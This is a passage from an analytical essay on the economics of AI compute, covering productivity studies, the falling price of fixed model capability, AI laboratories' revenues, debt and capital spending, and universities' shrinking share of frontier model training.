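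With any of the models, translators' average time per task fell from about 10 minutes to 7. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time by 12.3 percent, raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations, and raised earnings per minute, which combine speed and quality, by 16.1 percent. The time savings for each tenfold increase were 21.1 percent for slower translators and 4.9 percent for faster ones.

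The successor, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covered over 500 managers, consultants and data analysts, again with 13 models and a control group. Their tasks took 26 minutes on average and included writing reports, analysing data and making slides. Having any AI model raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent, and each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent. The estimated effect of each tenfold increase in compute alone was only about 6 percent and was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). Merali attributes 56 percent of the yearly gain to compute, but this share depends on the same uncertain estimate.

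The results for quality were stranger. On tasks of analysis and writing, the models' unaided answers improved by about half a point on a seven-point scale with each tenfold increase in compute. The best scored over 6, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. But people working with a model scored about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the output of the weaker models and made the output of the strongest ones worse. For these workers, most of the extra capability that developers had paid for never reached the finished product. (They used a plain chat window with few tools, so they may not have got the most out of the newer models.)

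Per worker, these returns are no steeper than the ImageNet curve. If each tenfold increase in compute raises a translator's earnings per minute by 16.1 percent, and these gains compound, doubling those earnings takes about 44,000 times the compute. The investment can still be profitable, because a developer trains the model once and any number of people can use it. For example, if users need 6 percent less time for their work with a $1 billion model than with a $100 million one, and each does 500 hours of suitable work a year worth $30 an hour, each saves 30 hours, or $900. A million users then save $900 million a year, which equals the difference in cost between the models. If the developer can charge for only a tenth of that saving, it needs ten million users to recover the difference in a year, before counting the cost of running the model.

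## The price of a fixed level of capability

Whether a better model pays off also depends on what each answer costs. Capability per dollar is how much a model can do for a given amount spent on running it. Researchers usually turn this around, hold the capability fixed and track its price. At least four different measures go by the name of the cost of AI:

- The price per token is what a supplier charges for each word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Suppliers usually quote it per million tokens.
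- The price of a fixed score is the least that a user must pay to reach, say, 80 percent on a particular benchmark.
- The price of a completed task is the price of one success, including failed attempts. If an attempt costs $1 and works half the time, a success costs $2 on average.
- The frontier cost is the cost of running the newest and best model on a benchmark.

The price per token can fall while the cost of an answer rises. If the price per token halves and a new model writes ten times as many tokens to answer a question, the answer costs five times as much.

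The price per token is a poor guide on its own, because the tokens may come from very different kinds of model. With three tokens read for every one written, a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 in March 2023 and $7.50 with GPT-4o in May 2024, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive of three models that OpenAI launched in July 2026, costs $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On the same mix, a million tokens cost $11.25, which is 50% more than with GPT-4o, but the model is much more capable.

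*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) documents a roughly 600-fold fall in token prices between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Halving every 1.1 years gives only a 44-fold fall in six years, so the arrival of smaller, cheaper models presumably accounts for much of the 600-fold fall.

### Token prices at a fixed score

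To hold capability fixed, Epoch AI took a well-known model's score on a benchmark, found the cheapest model that matched it at each later date, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the price. It did this for six benchmarks, and its main results cover April 2023 to March 2025. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

The table follows GPT-4's score of 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions at PhD level:

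| Date | Model that matched GPT-4 more cheaply | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 itself | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price of a fixed level of capability fell about 310-fold in 21 months. That is 27-fold a year calculated from the two endpoints, or 40-fold a year according to Epoch AI's fitted line. Most of the drop came in the six months to May 2024.

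GPT-4's score on this test was easy to match, because guessing alone gets 25 percent. On MMLU, a broader test of general knowledge where GPT-4 scored 86 percent, the price of matching it fell about 17-fold a year. The highest rates are the least reliable. The 900-fold figure appears to come from matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a trend fitted to just four models released within seven months. Epoch AI itself doubted whether the fastest declines would persist.

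### Counting the tokens a model uses

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and two colleagues, including Neil Thompson, instead measured the cost of running the whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest token price on offer, taken from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

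The cost of a fixed level of performance fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90 percent interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was 4.7-fold a year, but it rests on only 13 data points, so the interval is wide enough to include no decline. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the range as 5- to 10-fold a year.

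Epoch AI updated its estimate in September 2026, this time counting tokens as well, and put the decline at 13-fold a year. *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, reports that the researchers, Luke Emberson and David Roodman, tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks since 2023. Costs fell by about 47 percent a quarter on average, with declines of 50 to 52 percent for mathematics and 39 to 43 percent for games. For comparison, the price of DNA sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025, and the price of computing fell 1.51-fold a year between 1940 and 2001.

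### One score from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model of April 2025, could answer 81.25 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly at an average cost of $0.30 per question. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's three new models, reached the same score for $0.0004. Pplware gives the fall as 725-fold (the rounded prices imply 750). For a user with 1,000 such questions, the bill dropped from $300 to 40 cents in about 15 months. (Pplware dates o3 to January 2025, which would make it 18 months.)

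OpenAI launched Luna on 9 July at $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written. On 30 July it cut Luna's price by 80 percent (Willison, 2026), to $0.20 and $1.20. At the launch price, $0.0004 would buy fewer than 70 tokens of output, hardly enough to reason about a difficult science question. At the reduced price it buys up to about 330. The $0.0004 figure is therefore almost certainly based on the reduced price. Three weeks earlier the same answer would have cost about $0.002, which would still have been a fall of about 145-fold.

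OpenAI attributed the price cut to engineering. It had used Sol, the largest model of the family, to find work that its chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. Competition may also have influenced the timing. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks.

### Prices across the whole market

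These studies measure the price paid by a customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears, which most customers don't do. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built something closer to an official price index, covering the whole range of models on sale. Zhu combined 21,024 posted token prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from thousands of benchmark results, and calculated how the price at a given capability changed from month to month.

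Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a typical model that stayed on sale fell by 7 percent a year. A price index adjusted for capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. The average posted price rose slightly, but the adjusted index fell because new models offered more capability at similar prices. It fell most in the months when models such as DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered the market. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, though its last month was probably too early to reflect Luna's price cut.

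The estimated price decline is sensitive to which benchmarks make up the capability scale. Zhu flagged six of its benchmarks because models from different years behaved differently on them, possibly because newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the models' ranking, but it lowered the estimated decline to about 29 percent a year, with an interval that includes a rise in prices.

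Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task but could not establish whether it had fallen. A series starting in April 2025 shows the price rising 36 percent a year, one starting in September 2025 shows it more than doubling every year, and one starting in March 2026 shows a fall of 38 percent. The uncertainty interval for each estimate includes zero change. The main difficulty is that Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, made in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. Zhu withdrew a result on task prices reported in the paper's first version.

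### Why the estimates differ so much

| What has to be paid for | Source | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| A token from the same model | Zhu | 7% fall |
| A token at equal capability, all models on sale | Zhu | 1.7-fold fall |
| A token from the cheapest model with a fixed score | Epoch AI, 2025 | 9- to 900-fold fall |
| A fixed score, counting all tokens used | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold fall |
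| A fixed score, counting all tokens used | Epoch AI, 2026 | 13-fold fall |
| The best model of the day on a benchmark | Gundlach and colleagues | 3- to 18-fold rise |

Longer reasoning explains part of the gap between the two Epoch AI figures. A reasoning model can have a low price per token and still be expensive to use, because it writes thousands of tokens before it answers. A study based only on token prices understates the cost of using such a model.

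The age of the capability matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI's later study found the same pattern over time, with costs falling by an average of 66 percent a quarter when a score was new and 32 percent a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Compounded over a year, costs fell about 75-fold and 5-fold at those rates. Zhu's slower rates fit this pattern too. The lowest token price among models better than the January 2025 median fell by only 37 percent a year, but several suppliers already sold models at that level when the measurement began.

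Zhu's index also gives unused models the same weight as popular ones. For 56 models with usage data for 2025, the price decline was about 7-fold a year with equal weights and more than 20-fold when popular models counted for more. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests the 40 percent figure understates what active buyers gained.

Falling prices may also partly reflect shrinking profit margins, because the first supplier to offer a new capability can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate this effect from falling costs by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and sell access to, so suppliers can't charge much more than their costs. On GPQA Diamond, open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year, close to the 5.3-fold for all models. On the mathematics problems, they fell 4.7-fold a year, compared with 11.7-fold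 for all models, and competition may explain this 2.5-fold difference. After allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attributed a price fall of about threefold a year to better methods.

None of these studies can rule out that developers trained their models specifically for the tests, which would make ordinary work look cheaper than it is.

### Why the newest models cost more to run

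The cost of reaching any given score fell, but the cost of running the best model available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues examined. They explain that if computation becomes ten times cheaper, but scoring one percentage point higher takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at its most thorough setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

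People also give models longer tasks than they used to. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares ordinary questions with agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job by itself, reading files and running commands. A coding job uses about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single reasoning question, largely because the model rereads the accumulated history at each step. Suppliers charge less for text the model has recently processed, but a coding job still costs much more.

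A higher bill for a longer job is not necessarily a worse deal. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at the longest tasks that frontier models complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. At that length, the models cost roughly 3 percent of what the person would cost, and the share has not risen as the tasks got longer. At $100 an hour for the person, a one-hour task would cost $3 of computing and a twelve-hour task $36. The cost per task rises twelvefold, but so does the value of the work. (A model that fails half the time also needs somebody to check its results, which can easily cost more than the computing.)

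How long each new capability stays expensive is partly in dispute. Ord has argued that recent progress depends heavily on spending more computation on each answer, which users have to pay for every time. In a reply, Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. But it expects that reinforcement learning has become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3. The 725-fold fall in the price of matching o3's score suggests that the extra cost can disappear quickly, at least for exam questions.

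### Retraining an old model

Hernandez and Brown point out that savings from better hardware and better methods multiply, which makes it cheaper to train a model that matches an old result. If compute per dollar grew by 35 percent a year, the dollar cost of matching AlexNet's accuracy would fall about 360-fold over the same seven years in which the compute needed fell 44-fold.

By the same calculation, cheaper hardware alone had cut the chip cost of GPT-3's training compute to about $145,000 by 2025. If better methods also halved the compute needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for text prediction, a developer in 2025 could have matched GPT-3 with about $800 of chip time. Their interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives a range of $35 to $7,400. These are rough extrapolations, since the gains from better methods may depend on scale.

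Reproducing a result costs more than the chip time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cautions that large training runs take talented engineers, whose pay does not fall with the price of chips. But anyone repeating an old result knows that it is possible and can skip most of the experiments that the original developer paid for.

### First-time costs and later costs

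The 2020 study's $100 billion was the cost of reaching a new record, so falling prices for older capabilities do not refute it. Each new record can cost more than the last even when the cost of matching last year's record has fallen to a tenth of what it was. Thompson and Gundlach later found roughly this pattern in the cost of running models, and training costs follow it too. According to Hindustan Times, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, somewhat faster than the earlier estimates of 2.4- to 2.8-fold.

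The falling prices matter more for the premise that the gains are not worth the cost. A capability that only a few customers could afford at launch becomes cheap enough for routine use within a year or two, so its value to users can keep growing long after the developer has paid for the training run. But the developer may receive little of that value. When the cost of a new capability falls by two thirds in its first quarter, the developer can charge a premium only briefly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that customers have little reason to stay with a supplier once a cheaper one matches it.

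Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have improved if the cost of running the benchmark had not risen. Among the models with the best combinations of score and price, progress at constant cost was about half as fast on GPQA Diamond and about 15 percent slower on the mathematics problems. These estimates are uncertain because costs rose over time, which makes the effect of higher spending hard to separate from other progress. Among the seven models that set GPQA Diamond records, allowing for cost did not change the trend. Still, the estimates suggest that a freeze on spending per answer would have slowed progress without stopping it.

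## Whether revenue and financing can carry the spending

A developer has to recover the cost of a new model before competitors offer the same capability for less. Developers found the money to train GPT-4 and Grok 4, but those runs paid off only if they earned enough to cover their cost and a return for investors. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in its stock market listing, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale is further evidence that investors will pay, but they were betting on profits that Anthropic has yet to make.

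Five accounting terms are needed here:

- Revenue is what a company earns from its customers.
- Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving those customers.
- Operating cash flow is the cash that a business generates before any investment spending.
- Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres.
- Cash burn is the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the cash it takes in, leaving out money from investors and lenders.

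Operating profit or loss is revenue minus running costs, including research. Buying chips uses cash immediately but reduces profit gradually over the years the chips are in use, so a company can be very profitable and still run short of cash.

### Revenue against compute

| Company and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion (estimate from press reports) | $7.33 billion (company filing) | $0.61 |
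| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion (company filing) | about $10 billion (company filing) | $1.70 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion (leaked audited accounts) | $16 billion (press reports) | $0.82 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion (press reports of an investor presentation) | about $12.5 billion (a quarter of the $50 billion planned for the year) | $0.80 |

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's. OpenAI's compute bill for the third quarter is the least certain number in the table. It was probably somewhat higher than shown, because OpenAI's spending was rising during the year.

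Anthropic's revenue overtook its compute bill, but its third quarter was worse than its second, when it took in $2.08 per dollar of compute, according to Tom's Hardware. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company mainly blamed computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year deals. It bought $5 billion of such capacity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The loss also includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

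(Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was far larger, at $104 billion. But News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of it to changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did.)

OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The loss was larger than in the previous quarter, but it fell from 150 percent of revenue to about 109 percent. The $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*.

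The two companies' revenues are not fully comparable because Anthropic counts the whole price of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger, but it can't explain the gap between the two companies' losses, because Anthropic records its partners' fees as a cost.

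Run rates are even less reliable than quarterly revenue. In October 2026, OpenAI gave its run rate as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $40 billion.

### The accounts of one model generation

A company can lose money every year even if each of its models earns back its own cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer trains one model a year and sells it the following year. Each model earns twice what it cost to train, after the cost of serving customers, and for three years each costs four times as much as the one before:

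| Year | Spent on training the next model | Earned from last year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | nothing | $1 billion loss |
| 2 | $4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion loss |
| 3 | $16 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion loss |
| 4 | $16 billion | $32 billion | $16 billion profit |

The losses in the first three years come entirely from growth. In year 4, training costs stop rising and the company becomes profitable.

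A developer on this path is also financially fragile, because each new model costs more than the combined profits of the earlier ones. The first two models together made a profit of $5 billion. If the third earned back only half of its $16 billion cost, the company would lose $8 billion on it, more than that entire profit.

Anthropic's finances fit the favourable version of this example. In 2025 it had about $1.8 billion left after the computing cost of serving customers, less than half of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates it spent on research computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 it kept 66% of its revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. On revenue of $16.3 billion, that is about $10.8 billion, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the company's total expenses for 2025. As a group, the models Anthropic developed in 2025 very probably earned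 back their cost, though the company has not published accounts for any single model.

However, models don't sell for long. Versions released from April through September 2026 brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, a newsletter article on the company's share prospectus. A conventional software company can sell a product for years after developing it, but Anthropic has to keep replacing its models to maintain its revenue, so some of its research spending is effectively a cost of staying in business.

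In one illustration, OnlyCFO counts half of research and development as a direct cost of sales, which lowers Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 from 85 percent to about 55.5 percent. Counting all of it would leave a margin of about 26 percent, before marketing and partner fees. The true economic margin depends on how much research the company needs to keep its existing customers, which accounting rules cannot determine.

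The same test is not possible for OpenAI because its published totals do not separate the return on old models from investment in new ones. Its losses could come from rapid growth, as in the example, or from models that never earn back their cost.

### When capital expenditure passed cash flow

Most of the chips belong to cloud companies, which rent them to the laboratories. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown by about 70 percent a year since early 2023, while their operating cash flow had grown by about 23 percent a year. If both trends continued, expenditure would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Using different years to estimate the trends could move that date to the second or fourth quarter.

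Combined capital expenditure seems to have overtaken operating cash flow slightly earlier than expected. It was already higher by the second quarter, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies other than Oracle spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 22 percent more than in the second. To keep pace, cash flow would have had to grow about as much in three months as it usually did in a year, so the shortfall probably widened. Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) turned negative that quarter. Epoch AI's trend implied that this would not happen until about the third quarter of 2027.

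These companies can have a shortfall and still make money. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30 percent to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, while its free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Amazon could restore most of its free cash flow by building less. But the companies can no longer raise spending at the recent rate from their own income, so further growth in spending depends on outside money.

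The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, and Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. LaC News24 also reports a Bank of America forecast that large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. That shortfall, 14 percent of spending, looks manageable for such profitable companies, but less so if it recurs and grows every year.

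CoreWeave is in a much weaker position. It borrows money to buy AI chips and rents them out, and by the end of September 2026 it owed $47 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026). Its adjusted operating income for the quarter was $379 million, less than half of its $846 million interest expense. Even on the company's improved forecast, fourth-quarter operating income of about $800 million would not cover the expected $1.1 billion in interest. Some of its bonds yielded more than 15 percent before the results, a sign that investors saw a serious risk of default. CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue, but how much of it the company collects depends on whether its customers can pay.

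OpenAI also depends on outside money. It raised $11 billion in November 2026 as the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. If its cash burn matched its third-quarter operating loss, $20 billion would last about five and a half months. Cash burn and operating loss can differ considerably, because some costs need no immediate payment and some payments are recorded as expenses only later.

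### Lending against future revenue

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme. Lenders had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged, so they were not simply reacting to its success.

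The largest deal works in four steps:

1. Anthropic commits to leasing over a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for five years.
2. A company created for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion and buys the equipment in stages.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the equipment, and the chip company Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss.

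Anthropic therefore doesn't need the purchase price up front. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum loss of $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5 percent interest. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75 percent, but its holders are also repaid first, so the guarantee explains only part of the difference in rates. A similar arrangement raised $15.2 billion for five data centres, with Google promising support if the company renting them defaults.

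This is good evidence that a laboratory can borrow against revenue it has yet to earn, but weaker evidence of lenders' confidence in AI, because Broadcom is backing about 87 percent of the money for the chips. The partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, the chips alone would require up to about $700 billion of debt, and suppliers probably could not guarantee most of that.

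Guarantees also spread the risk to companies that already depend on the AI boom. Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic and Google about 13 percent, and both are also its suppliers and customers, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. If demand for AI fell, both companies could lose cloud revenue while their Anthropic shares lost value, and Google might also have to cover missed rent.

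### The sceptics and the optimists

The sceptics' simplest argument is that revenue is too low to justify the investment. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites a calculation by the investor David Cahn that the industry needed $600 billion of annual revenue to justify its infrastructure, when it was earning perhaps $50 billion to $100 billion. The gap had narrowed by October 2026, when Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was $81 billion, according to Mint, and OpenAI's was about $50 billion. Their combined run rate was about 18 percent of the $720 billion to $740 billion that the four largest cloud companies planned to spend in 2026.

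That comparison is too harsh, since chips bought in one year earn money for several, and cloud companies have other customers for them. If the equipment lasts five years, companies have to recover about $146 billion a year on a $730 billion investment, plus running costs and a return for investors. But another year of similar investment adds $146 billion to that annual amount, so revenue has to keep growing for as long as they keep building.

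Dubach also warns that the falling cost of running models could make existing chips obsolete before their owners have recovered what they paid for them. So far, market prices are evidence against this. Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter, and CoreWeave raised its prices in July. Better methods also let old chips do more work, which can make them more valuable if demand keeps growing.

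Anthropic's commitments are a stronger reason for doubt. It has agreed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with payments running to 2045. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that the company will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recover the money. Mint reports that Goldman Sachs doesn't expect Anthropic to generate positive free cash flow over a full year until 2030, although its free cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. The industry as a whole also faces a limit. Epoch AI notes that capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up the production of computing power from there would require dramatic economic changes.

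The optimists can point to revenue that has repeatedly grown faster than seemed plausible. According to Epoch AI, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. It has also used up little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Only about $70 billion of its commitments falls due within a year, which it could pay from cash even if its growth stopped.

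Anthropic's ability to make the later payments depends on revenue growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing deals will cost $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver the capacity. In the third quarter, compute costs equaled about 59 percent of Anthropic's revenue. At that ratio, $103 billion of compute requires revenue of about $175 billion a year, a little over twice the October run rate. If revenue kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47 percent a quarter, Anthropic would reach that level in about six months. At 10 percent a quarter, it would take two years, and the payments could come due before then.

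Growth slowed sharply from 144 percent in the second quarter, but the run rate still rose by $10 billion in October, or about 14 percent in a month. Revenue growth over the next year will therefore be a better guide to Anthropic's solvency than its current profit. For the industry, the most useful figures would be what each model earns before it is replaced, what three- or four-year-old chips rent for, and the interest rate on large loans without a supplier's guarantee. If models earn back their full development cost and lenders stop asking for guarantees, the optimists are probably right. If customers stop renting old chips before the debt on them is repaid, the sceptics' case becomes much stronger, even if models keep improving.

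## The prediction that universities would be priced out

Some people who warned about compute costs worried more about academics than about companies, because universities can't borrow against future revenue as AI laboratories can. In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues argued that the price of computation was making it hard for academics and students, especially in emerging economies, to take part in deep learning research. They wanted researchers to judge their work by efficiency as well as accuracy. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed called the problem the "compute divide" and tried to measure it.

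The worry combines three predictions: that universities would be unable to train frontier models, to do influential research, and to check what companies claim about their models. Any one of these could come true without the others. A university that can't afford to train a large model may still do influential research on one that a company has released.

### Who gained and who lost after 2012

Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences, 10 on AI and 47 on other areas, such as software engineering. They treated AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a surprise that made graphics chips valuable for AI research but barely affected the other areas.

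To estimate what would have happened without it, they used a method called generalised synthetic control. It looks for patterns that the AI conferences shared with the others before 2012, then uses the other conferences to predict the AI ones after 2012. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual number of papers and the predicted number:

| Authors' affiliation | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
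|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 0 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

(One sentence of the paper gives the loss for universities ranked 201–300 as 8, but the results table and the introduction both give 14.)

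The top universities gained nearly as much as the technology companies, partly by working with companies. Joint papers by companies and universities rose by about 41 per conference per year, while papers by companies alone rose by 8. The increase in joint papers was six times as large for the top 50 universities as for those ranked 301–500.

The method passed two sensible checks, showing no effect when Ahmed and Wahed pretended that the breakthrough had come in 2009 or when they applied it to software engineering conferences. When they divided the credit for each paper among its authors, universities ranked 51–200 lost ground too.

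The evidence that compute caused the split is weaker. After 2012, AI research also needed large datasets and people trained in deep learning, and companies had more of both. Ahmed and Wahed themselves cite a count of 180 professors whom large companies hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. They also found that companies' share of AI research rose along with OpenAI's yearly figures for compute, but that share would also correlate with anything else in AI that grew over those years.

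### Training frontier models

The prediction about training came true. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), by Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, including Neil Thompson, examines 650 notable models and counts as large those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Academic laboratories produced around 65 percent of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone produced 81 percent.

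Companies have since become even more dominant. Epoch AI's list of notable models, used in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), has 95 entries for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one. The list leaves out many of the smaller models that universities release, but those are not frontier models.

Cost is an obvious reason why academics train few of the largest models. Ahmed and Wahed give the annual budget of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world, as $90 million. Training Grok 4 cost more than five times that. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a large cluster also needs specialist engineers, while PhD students often work alone or in small teams. Academics may also be less interested in such projects, because a small improvement in a well-explored area can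 be worth a lot to a company even if scientists learn little from it.

Public money has paid for large models, though not at the frontier. BigScience, a research collaboration supported in part by the French public computing organisation GENCI, released the language model BLOOM in 2022. BLOOM was about the size of GPT-3, which was released two years earlier.

### What academics can train on their own hardware

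In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four graphics chips (GPUs) for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. The sample was small and recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth.

Larger studies give a similar picture, however. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, also found a median of four GPUs, in papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Published figures may be somewhat low. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number of GPUs with what the first author told them, and in 46 percent of cases the author had used more. (In 15 percent, the author had used fewer.)

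Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted hardware details from papers at three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers with enough detail, the median rated speed of the hardware rose 14-fold, from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the speed of four A100s. Frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, or 1,000- to 3,000-fold in five years. Part of that growth comes from longer training runs, but the typical researcher still fell much further behind.

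Averages also hide large differences between institutions. In Germany, 55 of 64 universities have their own computing cluster, compared with 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). Australian institutions had an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). One professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming-grade GPUs.

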